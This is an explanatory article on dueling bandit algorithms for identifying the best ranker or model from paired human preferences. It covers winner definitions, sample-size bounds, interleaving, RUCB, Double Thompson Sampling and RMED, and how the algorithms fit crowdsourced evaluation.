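# Dueling bandits for ranking systems by human preference: sequential feedback, open-ended budgets and their adaptation to crowdsourcing

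## Finding the best system from paired preferences

In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm tries to find the best of several candidates using only choices between two of them at a time. The candidates, which evaluators call systems, may be search rankers, translation programs, speech synthesisers or language models. A person compares the outputs of two systems for the same input and picks the better one. The algorithm then uses all the choices so far to decide which two systems to compare next.

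The name "dueling bandits" comes from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics and machine learning in which a gambler has to work out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play without knowing their payouts. In the dueling version, the gambler sees only which of two machines did better on one try, not the payouts. The literature therefore calls a system an arm and a comparison a duel. The earliest work inferred preferences from search engine users' clicks, and later work used paid judges.

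### Why ask for a preference

Judges can choose between two outputs without sharing a common scale. If they instead score each output, say from 1 to 5, one judge may give a 4 where another gives a 3, so the average reflects the judges' habits as well as the quality of the outputs. *Active Evaluation* (Mohankumar and Khapra, 2022) also lists two other problems with scores: high variance and sequence effects, in which the item a judge has just seen shifts the score of the next one. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Craswell and colleagues, 2022), a study of web search, adds that judges choose between two items faster and more accurately than they assign grades, and that they notice fine distinctions that grading one item at a time can miss.

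The size of the advantage varies considerably. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both preference and rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the experts was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings, and the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. The gain was much smaller in translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared plain preferences with the standard method, in which professional translators mark the errors in one translation at a time. Agreement rose only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English, and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Plain preferences had a clearer advantage in cost, which Song and colleagues estimate is about a third lower.

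Noise aside, however, a preference carries less information than a score, because it yields a single bit while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on crowdsourcing platforms in which scores were often much noisier than comparisons, and concludes that comparing is better only if its noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail. Preferences can also place A above B without showing whether either is any good, which is why Zhao and colleagues kept some ratings to anchor their scale.

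The number of pairs adds more to the cost. K systems form K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 systems, 378 for 28, and 1,225 for 50. Zhao and colleagues had 50 paintings in each category and paid for judgments on 612 of the 1,225 pairs. Song and colleagues considered it impractical to compare all their translation systems and picked five pairs per language direction. Each pair also needs many answers, because people disagree.

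### The preference matrix and the gap

The preference matrix gives, for each pair of systems i and j, the probability p_ij that a person prefers the output of i to that of j in one comparison. One of the two outputs has to win, so p_ji = 1 − p_ij. Where judges may also answer "no difference", a common remedy is to count that answer as half a win for each system.

The gap between systems i and j is Δ_ij = p_ij − ½, and i beats j if the gap is positive. A gap of 0.20 means that 70% of answers favour i, which a few dozen answers will usually reveal. A gap of 0.01 takes a very large number of answers to distinguish from chance. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that if the gap is exactly zero, no finite number of comparisons can establish whether one system beats the other.

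p_ij reflects several sources of randomness. The input is usually drawn at random from a test set, and a system that translates news well may translate a particular sentence badly. Judges also differ, and Yan and colleagues separate honest differences of opinion from mistakes due to distraction or lack of training, noting that better judges can reduce only the mistakes. The standard model simplifies by assuming that the probabilities stay the same over time and that each answer is independent of the others. With human judges, independence means that a new person must judge each repeat of a pair.

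### Three meanings of "best"

When systems are scored, the best one is the one with the highest average. Paired preferences allow several definitions of the best system, which can give different winners. The following matrix shows an example with three systems, where each entry is the probability that the row's system beats the column's system.

| | against A | against B | against C | Systems beaten | Borda score |
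|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.48 | – | 0.90 | 1 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.10 | – | 0 | 0.29 |

A Condorcet winner is a system that beats every other system, which here is A. A Copeland winner is a system that beats the largest number of others. This is also A, because no system can beat more opponents than one that beats them all. The Borda score is a system's probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the others, and B has by far the highest.

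Whether A or B is the best system is a matter of judgment. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) discuss a more extreme case in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, with T-shirt designs as the candidates. One design wins 51% of the time against every rival. Another wins every comparison except those against the first design, where it wins 49%. They think it is clear that the second design should win. Still, if people were offered only A and B, a majority would choose A. A system's Borda score also depends on which other systems are included. Removing C, the worst of the three, makes A the Borda winner as well.

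Now change one pair slightly, so that C beats A with probability 0.52 instead of losing with 0.48.

| | against A | against B | against C | Systems beaten | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.48 | – | 0.90 | 1 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.10 | – | 1 | 0.31 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and this cycle means there is no Condorcet winner. All three systems are Copeland winners, so the Copeland rule doesn't choose among them, although it would discard a fourth system that lost to all three. B remains the Borda winner. A shift of four percentage points in one pair removed the Condorcet winner but barely changed the Borda scores, and Jamieson and colleagues count this robustness among the Borda criterion's merits.

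Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the public ranks the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in a model of people ranking n responses, the probability of a cycle among them approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

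A cycle among the losing systems does not harm an algorithm that only has to find the winner. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) give an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models. On a task with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model. Among the others, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The existence of a Condorcet winner was the only one of the usual assumptions that held in all the language-model matrices they tested.

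The assumption that a Condorcet winner exists looks weaker for search engines. Jamieson and colleagues found none in a matrix they built from a Microsoft web search dataset. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) describe realistic cases in which the chance of having one falls quickly as the number of rankers grows. They warn that an algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner may keep making comparisons and never reach a decision. Copeland and Borda winners always exist, though several systems may tie for either.

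### Assumptions that save comparisons

If the preference matrix could contain any values, an algorithm could learn little about one pair of systems from comparing another. Researchers therefore assume that the matrix has some structure, and each assumption lets an algorithm skip certain comparisons.

The mildest assumption beyond a Condorcet winner is a **total order**: the systems can be listed from best to worst so that each beats all those below it. This rules out cycles, so an algorithm that has seen A beat B and B beat C can skip comparing A with C. But the order doesn't show how large the gaps are, and near-ties can still make the search require many comparisons. A mediocre system may be almost level with most of the others and lose clearly to only one, which the algorithm then has to find. Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*,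 proved that under this assumption alone the number of comparisons needed to find a near-best system grows with the square of K. If there is a Condorcet winner and every gap exceeds some fixed size, the method in Wang and Ding (2026), *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, needs a number of comparisons that grows only in proportion to K, even with cycles among the losing systems.

**Strong stochastic transitivity** restricts the gaps. If i ranks above j and j above k, then Δ_ik is at least as large as the larger of Δ_ij and Δ_jk, so a pair further apart in the ranking is never harder to tell apart. The first matrix above has a total order but violates this condition, since B beats C by 0.40 while A, which ranks above B, beats C by only 0.02. Where the condition holds, the best system is also the strongest opponent of every other system. An algorithm with a good leader can therefore test the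 rest against that leader without searching for better opponents. It can also drop a loser permanently, because any system that beats the winner would beat the loser by at least as much. The Condorcet and Borda criteria also pick the same system.

Finding the best of K systems under strong stochastic transitivity takes a number of comparisons proportional to K, according to *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues. A full ranking still takes a number proportional to K², because hundreds of pairs may be tied and only one may have a visible gap.

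The **stochastic triangle inequality** states that Δ_ik is at most Δ_ij + Δ_jk. If a knockout tournament lets a slightly worse system through in several rounds, the final winner is behind the true best by no more than the sum of those errors. An algorithm can therefore skip the many comparisons needed to settle near-ties exactly. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, built a tournament on this idea, with an allowance for error that shrinks each round so that the total stays below a chosen limit. Combined with strong stochastic transitivity, the inequality also reduces the number of comparisons needed for a full ranking from K² to roughly K log K.

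The **Bradley-Terry model** makes the strongest assumption. It gives each system a positive strength w_i and sets p_ij = w_i / (w_i + w_j). If θ_i is the logarithm of w_i, then p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)), so only the difference between two scores matters. For 28 systems, the model has 27 free parameters instead of 378, and an algorithm can predict the result for a pair that nobody has judged. For example, if A beats B with probability 0.60 and B beats C with probability 0.60, the odds are 1.5 in each case. Under the model, the odds that A beats C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.69. The model's probabilities always satisfy both of the previous conditions.

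How far to trust such assumptions depends on the material. Yan and colleagues accept strong stochastic transitivity for search results because earlier experiments found that the preferences of dedicated judges were very nearly transitive, but they do not assume the triangle inequality. If the cycle that Gharat and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena reflects real preferences and not just chance in the votes, those preferences have no total order, and no choice of strengths in the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce them.

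### The bill for settling every pair

How many comparisons does one pair need? Suppose that m people compare systems i and j, and let p̂ be the fraction who prefer i. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that this fraction is far from the truth:

P(|p̂ − p_ij| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²)

Here e is the margin of error. To keep the chance of a larger error below d, set the right-hand side equal to d and solve for m. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2me² = ln(d/2), and hence

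m = (1/(2e²)) ln(2/d)

For e = 0.05 and d = 0.05, the factor 1/(2e²) is 200 and ln 40 is about 3.69, so m is about 738. If the true gap is at least 0.05 in either direction, 738 answers will put the right system ahead with a probability of at least 95%. The formula covers errors on both sides, so an evaluator who only needs to know which system wins can replace ln(2/d) with ln(1/d) and use 600 answers. The value of m does not depend on the number of systems, and the error probability d has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. The margin e has a much larger effect, since e = 0.10 takes 185 comparisons and e = 0.01 takes over 18,000.

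Among Mohankumar and Khapra's datasets, the one with the most systems has 28, all of which write paraphrases. Settling each of the 378 pairs in this way would take 378 × 738, or about 279,000 comparisons. Yan and colleagues paid nearly 36 cents per judgment for their search results, and at that price the comparisons would cost about $100,000. With a 5% risk on every pair, up to 19 of the 378 verdicts would still be wrong on average. The simplest way to get all of them right with 95% probability is to divide d by 378, which raises the number of comparisons to 1,925 per pair and about 728,000 in total.

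An evaluator who wants only the best system does not need to know whether the 19th beats the 20th, so most of that money would go on unnecessary comparisons. If someone named the best system in advance, checking it against the other 27 would take about 20,000 comparisons at the same margin. Clear differences need even fewer, because Falahatgar and colleagues treat m as a cap for each pair and stop earlier when the lead is already convincing. The margin of error is then somewhat wider, since checking the data repeatedly creates more chances for a random lead to look convincing.

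Choosing the right opponent can save even more comparisons. In the first matrix above, A beats C by only 0.02, and the formula requires 4,612 comparisons to confirm it. B beats C by 0.40, so 12 comparisons are enough to show that C loses to B and cannot be the Condorcet winner. However, the evaluator does not know in advance that B is the opponent to use. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, express the total number of comparisons as a trade-off between searching for such opponents and confirming the results, and prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off, up to logarithmic factors.

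### What to optimise, and when answers arrive

Before choosing an algorithm, we still need to know what it should optimise and when it will receive the annotators' answers. People often treat these as one question.

Much of the literature minimises **regret**, the total shortfall from showing people systems worse than the best one. In the usual definition, each comparison adds the average of the gaps by which the best system beats the two systems shown. If those gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, the comparison adds 0.15. Some papers count only the gap for the better of the two systems (weak regret) or only the gap for the worse (strong regret). Regret makes sense when the judges are customers, who suffer from poor results. Oddly, the ideal comparison under this measure sets the best system against itself, which adds no regret but yields no information.

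Under **fixed confidence**, the algorithm must name the best system with an error probability below a chosen level, using as many comparisons as it needs. That number is unknown beforehand and depends on the gaps. Every comparison counts equally toward the total, however bad the systems in it. Under a **fixed budget**, the number of comparisons is set in advance, and the aim is to make the probability of a wrong answer as small as possible. Saad and colleagues, however, use "budget" for the number of comparisons that a fixed-confidence algorithm turns out to need.

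An algorithm that keeps regret low may be poor at measuring differences between options. In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) compared Double Thompson Sampling, a popular regret-minimising algorithm, with choosing pairs at random, running 5,000 simulated studies for each of several conditions. The algorithm had lower regret and gave nearly every participant the best option. But it needed more participants to detect differences between options, and it produced false positives more often when there were no differences. Paid judges lose nothing by reading a poor output, so Yan and colleagues count comparisons instead of regret.

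Most dueling-bandit algorithms assume **sequential feedback**, in which each answer arrives before the algorithm chooses the next pair. With **batches**, or rounds, the algorithm chooses a set of comparisons together and sees all their answers before choosing the next set. If a single batch contains every comparison, the algorithm cannot adapt. With **delayed feedback**, the algorithm has to choose further pairs before an answer arrives. With **asynchronous feedback**, answers arrive at irregular times while other comparisons are still with judges, so there may never be a moment when all the results are in.

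Any of the three goals can be combined with any of these timetables. An algorithm with a fixed budget of 1,000 comparisons can run them one at a time or in ten batches of 100, and a search engine that minimises regret can receive clicks as they happen or in a nightly file. On a crowdsourcing platform, where dozens of people are ready to work at the same time, a strictly sequential algorithm would keep all but one of them waiting.

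## Search engines: choosing rankers from clicks

The dueling bandit problem grew out of web search. A ranker is a program that scores documents against a user's query and lists them in order, and a search engine's operator often has several to choose from. Operators usually chose by paying people to label documents as relevant or irrelevant, then computing a quality score for each ranker from the labels. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, objected that such labels are expensive and don't reflect who is searching or in what context. They proposed learning from users' clicks while the search engine is running.

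### How a click becomes a vote

Clicks are a poor way to score a ranker on its own, because people tend to click on the results at the top of the page whether or not those results are relevant. Interleaving avoids this problem by using each search to compare two rankers. The search engine merges their results into one list and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result. In a common version, team-draft interleaving, the rankers take turns adding their highest-ranked result that is not yet on the list, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round.

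Suppose ranker A lists pages 1, 2, 3 and ranker B lists pages 2, 4, 1. If A goes first in the first round and B in the second, the user sees pages 1 (from A), 2 (from B), 4 (from B) and 3 (from A), in that order. Clicking on pages 2 and 4 counts as a vote for B, and the user doesn't need to know about the comparison. Each ranker has the same chance of going first, so users' habit of clicking near the top favours neither ranker on average. Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016) report in *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* that interleaving needs 10 to 100 times less data than absolute click measures to detect small differences between rankers.

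One search is therefore one comparison, and p_ij is the chance that ranker i wins the vote when the search engine interleaves it with ranker j. An algorithm must then choose the two rankers for the next search. Yue and Joachims treated rankers as points in a continuous space of settings. On each query, their algorithm compares the current settings with a slightly altered copy and, if the copy wins, moves towards it. They proved that the regret over T queries grows no faster than T^(3/4). The limit on average regret per query therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries.

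*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) considers a fixed list of K rankers, for which learning can be much faster. In their example, a company installs a search system on a new customer's internal network and has to find out which built-in ranker suits that customer's documents. They measure success by regret, adding the two rankers' gaps instead of averaging them, which only doubles the figures.

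### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, picks one ranker at random as the champion and compares it with each of the others in turn, over and over. For each opponent it stores the number of comparisons n and the champion's win rate p̂. It also computes a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true probability:

p̂ ± √(ln(1/δ) / n), with δ = 1/(TK²)

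Here T is the total number of comparisons in the run, which the operator has to supply. If the whole interval lies above one half, the algorithm drops the opponent. If it lies below one half, the algorithm drops the champion, makes the opponent the new champion, and resets all the counts to zero. When only the champion remains, the search engine uses it for all remaining searches.

When a champion is beaten, an improved version called Interleaved Filter 2 also removes every opponent that was behind the old champion at that moment, even if the lead was too small to be convincing. Strong stochastic transitivity justifies this, because a ranker that clearly beats the old champion very probably also beats the rankers that were losing to the old champion.

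T affects the run only by changing how much evidence the algorithm requires before eliminating a ranker. With four rankers and T = 10,000, a champion that keeps winning 60% of its comparisons with an opponent needs about 1,200 comparisons to eliminate it. With T = 1,000,000, it needs about 1,660.

Telling apart two rankers with a gap of Δ takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/Δ². Each comparison adds at most a few times Δ to the regret, so the regret from one such contest is proportional to 1/Δ. Interleaved Filter 2 needs about K contests on average, so its expected regret is at most a constant times (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is now the gap between the two best rankers. Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth for every set of rankers.

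However, the proof assumes a total order, strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, conditions that real rankers often violate. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) examined 64 simple rankers that each sorted documents by a single feature. The probability that a subset of these rankers had a Condorcet winner was above 0.97 at every subset size, but the probability of a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

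Yue and Joachims's *Beat the Mean Bandit* had already relaxed the transitivity condition by introducing a parameter γ, which measures how badly the rankers violate it. But the operator has to supply γ, and the regret bound grows with its seventh power. In Zoghi and colleagues' experiment with 16 rankers, γ was 4.85, which multiplies the bound by about 63,000.

### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

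Zoghi and colleagues' own algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it does not require T. It stores a table of wins, where w_ij is the number of times system i has beaten system j. Before step t it computes an index for every pair:

u_ij = w_ij / (w_ij + w_ji) + √(α ln t / (w_ij + w_ji))

The first term is the observed win rate of i against j. The second is an allowance for luck, which shrinks as the pair is compared more often and grows slowly with t. The index is therefore an optimistic estimate of p_ij. RUCB sets it well above one half for a pair with no comparisons, and u_ii is always one half. The constant α must exceed one half, and Zoghi and colleagues set it to 0.51 in their experiments.

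RUCB then chooses the two systems as follows:

1. The candidates are the systems whose index is at least one half against every opponent. RUCB picks one of them at random as the champion. If there are no candidates, it picks any system.
2. The opponent is the system with the highest index against the champion.
3. A user compares the two, and RUCB adds one win to the table.

The following table shows invented results for four systems after 200 comparisons. Each entry is the number of times the row's system beat the column's system.

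| Wins | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| B | 22 | – | 32 | 31 |
| C | 10 | 8 | – | 11 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 9 | – |

At step 201, α ln t is 0.51 × 5.30, or about 2.70. A has won 28 of its 50 comparisons with B, so its index against B is 0.56 + √(2.70/50), or about 0.79. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Index | against A | against B | against C | against D |
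|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

At step 201, C and D each have an index below one half against B, so only A and B are candidates. Suppose the random choice makes B the champion. A has the highest index against B, 0.79, so the user compares A with B. If A wins, its record against B becomes 29 to 22, and B's index against A falls from 0.67 to 0.66.

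At step 202, the candidates are still A and B. Suppose A is now the champion. B has the best win rate against A, but D has the highest index against A, 0.72, because A and D have been compared only 20 times. The user therefore compares A with D. If A wins, D's index falls to 0.69.

**Step 203 onwards.** If A remains the champion, D is again its opponent. After A wins twice more, D's index falls to 0.65, and B becomes the opponent with 0.66.

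D can still become a candidate for champion again. Its index against B rises as ln t grows, and reaches one half at step 377 if the two are not compared again. Keeping D out of the candidates at step t requires about α ln t / Δ² comparisons between B and D, where Δ is now the observed gap of 0.275. This is 47 comparisons at step 1,000 and 93 at step 1,000,000. The required number only doubles between those steps because it grows with ln t, and this growth is the source of the logarithm in the regret bounds.

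In 2013 Zoghi and colleagues proved a bound that grows as K² log T. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) added a randomised step to the choice of champion and lowered the bound to K log T.

### Double Thompson Sampling

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) uses the same table of wins but replaces most of the optimism with random draws. The algorithm gives each unknown p_ij a Beta distribution with parameters w_ij + 1 and w_ji + 1, which is wide when the pair has few comparisons and narrows as they accumulate. For A against B in the example, the distribution is centred near 0.56, and about one draw in five falls below one half, which puts B ahead.

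To choose the first system, the algorithm counts the opponents against which each system's RUCB index exceeds one half, and keeps only the systems with the highest count. In the example, these are A and B, with three opponents each. The algorithm then draws a value for every pair and picks the remaining system that beats the most opponents in these draws.

To choose the second system, the algorithm makes fresh draws for every system against the first. It excludes systems that have already clearly beaten the first, because another comparison would add little, and picks the one with the highest draw from the rest. The first system is also a candidate, with a fixed value of one half. After the comparison, the algorithm adds the result to the table, which changes the distribution for that pair.

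Wu and Liu use an extreme case to show why the draws alone are not enough. Suppose the Condorcet winner beats every other system with probability only 0.501, while a second system beats every system except the winner every time. In the draws, the second system will usually have more victories than the winner, so the algorithm could keep choosing it first for a very long time. The RUCB index eventually removes it, once the two have been compared enough times.

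The algorithm also works when there is no Condorcet winner, because it looks for a Copeland winner. If no pair is exactly tied, its regret grows at most as K² log T. With a Condorcet winner and one further condition that excludes certain ties, Wu and Liu reduce this bound to K log T + K² log log T.

### Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence

Instead of an index for each pair, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED) computes one number for each system, which measures the evidence that the system is not the Condorcet winner. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, built it on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a win rate p and an even chance:

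d(p, ½) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

The divergence d(p, ½) is zero at p = ½ and grows as p moves away from it. For system i, RMED adds up N_ij · d(p̂_ij, ½) over every opponent j that has won at least half of its comparisons with i, where N_ij is the number of those comparisons. The total is I_i, and exp(−I_i) serves as a likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner.

In the example, A leads all its opponents, so I_A = 0. B trails only A, so I_B = 50 × 0.0072 = 0.36. I_C is 9.41 and I_D is 7.41, mostly because C and D lost heavily to B.

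A system remains a candidate at step t if its total exceeds the lowest total by no more than ln t + f(K), where f(K) is a constant that depends on the number of systems. With the setting from Komiyama and colleagues' experiments, the limit at step 201 is 6.52, and A and B are the candidates. The basic version, RMED1, compares every pair once and then loops through the candidates, choosing an opponent for each. It chooses the system with the lowest total if that system is ahead of the candidate or level with it. It also chooses that system if the candidate leads all its opponents, in which case the candidate may be compared with itself. Otherwise, it chooses the opponent against which the candidate has done worst.

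Komiyama and colleagues also calculated the lowest long-run regret that any algorithm can achieve if it performs acceptably on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. Ruling out system i by comparing it with a stronger system j takes about ln T / d(p_ij, ½) comparisons. As in the earlier three-system example, the best choice of j need not be the winner. In one of their matrices, system 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6, and the others form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. Ruling out system 2 takes about 50 ln T comparisons with system 1, but only 2.7 ln T with system 4. Using system 4 makes the regret about nine times lower, even though neither system 2 nor system 4 is the winner.

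A second version, RMED2, estimates as it runs which opponent rules out each ranker with the least regret, and it had much lower regret than RMED1 on this matrix. On a matrix of six rankers from the search engine of the preprint server arXiv, the best opponent for every other ranker was the winner, which RMED1 was already using. A third version, RMED2FH, fixes its estimates at the start and needs to know T. Komiyama and colleagues proved that its regret matches the lower limit, including the constant in front of log T.

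### Why comparisons concentrate on the winner

The regret bounds below treat the preference matrix as fixed. Smaller gaps make the constants larger.

| Algorithm | Needs T in advance | Main assumption | Regret grows at most as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter 2 | yes | total order, strong stochastic transitivity, triangle inequality | K log T |
| RUCB (2014) | no | Condorcet winner | K log T |
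| Double Thompson Sampling | no | no exact ties | K² log T, or K log T + K² log log T with a Condorcet winner |
| RMED1 | no | Condorcet winner | K log T |
| RMED2FH | yes | Condorcet winner | K log T, with the lowest possible constant |

If total regret grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, the average regret per comparison approaches zero. When there is a single best system, any comparison between two different systems adds some regret under the usual definition, so the average can approach zero only if nearly all comparisons in a long run set the best system against itself.

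The order of growth poorly predicts which algorithm does best in practice. In Komiyama and colleagues' simulations, RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on every dataset except the cyclic one. Wu and Liu then found that Double Thompson Sampling had lower regret than RMED1 on five rankers from a Microsoft search dataset, although Double Thompson Sampling has a weaker proven bound. In *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits*, Li (2021) suspects that this bound is loose.

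Li writes that experiments with hundreds or even thousands of rankers are commonplace. With 1,000 rankers, RMED1's opening pass alone would take 499,500 comparisons. MergeRUCB, a variant of RUCB, avoids comparing all pairs by splitting the rankers into small groups and merging the groups as rankers drop out.

### Each choice uses every earlier answer

Wu and Liu define a dueling-bandit algorithm as a function from the history to a pair. The history at step t consists of every pair chosen in steps 1 to t − 1 and every answer, so the definition does not allow a comparison whose answer is still outstanding. In Yue and Joachims' algorithm, too, each step is one query, and its result determines the settings for the next.

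The proofs assume that every requested comparison has been answered. Zoghi and colleagues' proof for RUCB bounds how often the algorithm can compare a losing pair. After N comparisons of systems i and j, the pair's confidence interval has width 2√(α ln t / N). Outside a short initial period, and with high probability, RUCB chooses the pair only if this width is at least as large as the smaller of the two gaps by which the Condorcet winner beats i and j. RUCB therefore stops choosing the pair once N exceeds 4α ln t divided by the square of that gap. The regret depends on the number of comparisons requested, but the width depends on the number of answers received. The proof uses N for both numbers, which are equal only if every answer has arrived.

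In the example, RUCB chooses D at step 202 when A is champion. If ten judges are waiting and no answers come back, the table stays the same, and the small increase in ln t doesn't change the order of the indices. Each judge gets either A against D or B against A, depending only on which candidate is randomly chosen as champion. A sequential run would have moved on to other opponents after a few results.

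Even for a search engine, the sequential assumption holds only approximately, because many people search at the same time. Wu and Liu note that feedback typically arrives in periodic batches. But a click usually follows within seconds of the search, and a short delay affects only a small share of the millions of searches still to come, so the sequential model was a reasonable simplification for its original purpose.

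### Clicks cost nothing to collect

A search engine records clicks from searches that users would make anyway, with no extra effort from them. The operator pays nothing for a comparison, but users who get poor results are worse off. Brost and colleagues point out that in the worst case these users may abandon the service.

This makes the number of comparisons a poor measure of regret. Yue and colleagues contrast their problem with earlier work on finding the largest of several items by noisy comparisons, in which every comparison counts equally. Suppose two poor rankers both lose almost every comparison with the best one, and the gap between them is 0.01. Finding the better of the two takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, each with a regret of nearly 0.5, for a total of about 5,000. Separating the best ranker from a close rival with the same gap takes just as many comparisons, and would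 cost the same if each judgment were paid for, but the average regret is only 0.005 per comparison, or 50 in total. A regret-minimising algorithm can therefore tolerate the second contest but has to avoid the first.

Free comparisons also explain the scale of the experiments. Zoghi and colleagues ran RUCB for 4.5 million comparisons on sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers. At the previous section's price of nearly 36 cents per judgment, one such run would cost about $1.6 million. They simulated the users by using a click model based on hand-assigned relevance labels to produce a preference matrix, then drawing votes at random from that matrix. These experiments compare the algorithms under the standard model but do not test whether real clicks follow it.

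The comparisons don't have to end, because the search engine keeps running. An algorithm that has found a good ranker can keep using it while occasionally checking the others. Zoghi and colleagues call this the horizonless setting, and consider it more relevant in practice than fixing the number of comparisons, T, because nobody knows beforehand how many will be enough. The algorithm explores more than it needs to if T is too large, and if T is too small, the run ends without an answer and the operator has to start again with a larger value. Someone with a fixed sum to spend on judgments doesn't have to guess, because the money determines T.

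### What a known horizon guarantees

Some of these methods do have a budget. Interleaved Filter and RMED2FH take T as an input, as does SAVAGE, an earlier algorithm that Zoghi and colleagues used as a baseline. The operator can also stop RUCB after T comparisons, and it then returns the system that is ahead of the most opponents.

However, T has a different role here than in a fixed-budget problem. T sets how cautious Interleaved Filter is, and the algorithm's theorem bounds the regret up to T, not the probability of a wrong answer at that point. Yue and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns the best ranker with probability at least 1 − 1/T, but only if it has time to finish. They also allow for runs in which exploration would take longer than T, where the regret bound still holds but the algorithm has not yet returned a ranker.

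For example, suppose the two best of four rankers have a gap of 0.02, and T is 10,000. Interleaved Filter would need about 30,000 comparisons to tell which is better, so it reaches T without eliminating either. Even if it spent all 10,000 comparisons on this pair, the regret would be only 100, since the average regret per comparison is 0.01. Judged by regret, this is a good result, because nearly every user received results almost as good as the best available. But an evaluator who had paid for 10,000 judgments to find the best ranker still could not name it with confidence.

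RUCB's theorems also bound regret and the number of comparisons per pair, but they do not directly bound the chance of naming the wrong system at T. Zoghi and colleagues measured that chance in simulations, where RUCB reached higher accuracy than SAVAGE in about 20% of the time SAVAGE took, without knowing T. This is encouraging for an evaluator with a fixed budget, but the result is for particular sets of rankers and is not guaranteed for others.

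### When the winner meets itself

Interleaving a ranker with itself produces that ranker's ordinary list of results, so a search engine that compares the winner with itself is showing users the winner's results. Interleaved Filter does this once it has eliminated the other rankers. Komiyama and colleagues show that low regret requires such comparisons, which yield no information.

RUCB doesn't compare the champion with itself until every opponent's index against the champion has fallen below one half. If the win rates in the four-system example never change, then by step 10,000 RUCB will have compared A and B about 1,300 times, other pairs about 500 times, and A with itself the remaining 8,200 or so times. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, RUCB compares A and B only about 330 more times, and more than 99% of its comparisons are of A with itself.

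The extra budget therefore adds little certainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that m comparisons put the wrong system ahead is at most exp(−2mΔ²). RUCB makes about α ln T / Δ² comparisons with a close rival, so this bound becomes T^(−2α), or roughly 1/T. Ten times the budget lowers it about tenfold. If the evaluator instead spent a constant share of the budget on the deciding pair, m would grow in proportion to T, and the bound would fall exponentially.

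The other two algorithms start comparing a system with itself much sooner. After the 200 comparisons in the example, A leads B by 28 wins to 22. If the two systems were equally good, A would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. Even so, RMED1's next loop compares A with A and B with A, so half of its comparisons give no information. Double Thompson Sampling compares A with itself whenever the draws for B, C and D all fall below one half. With these counts, that happens in about 70% of the steps in which A is the first system.

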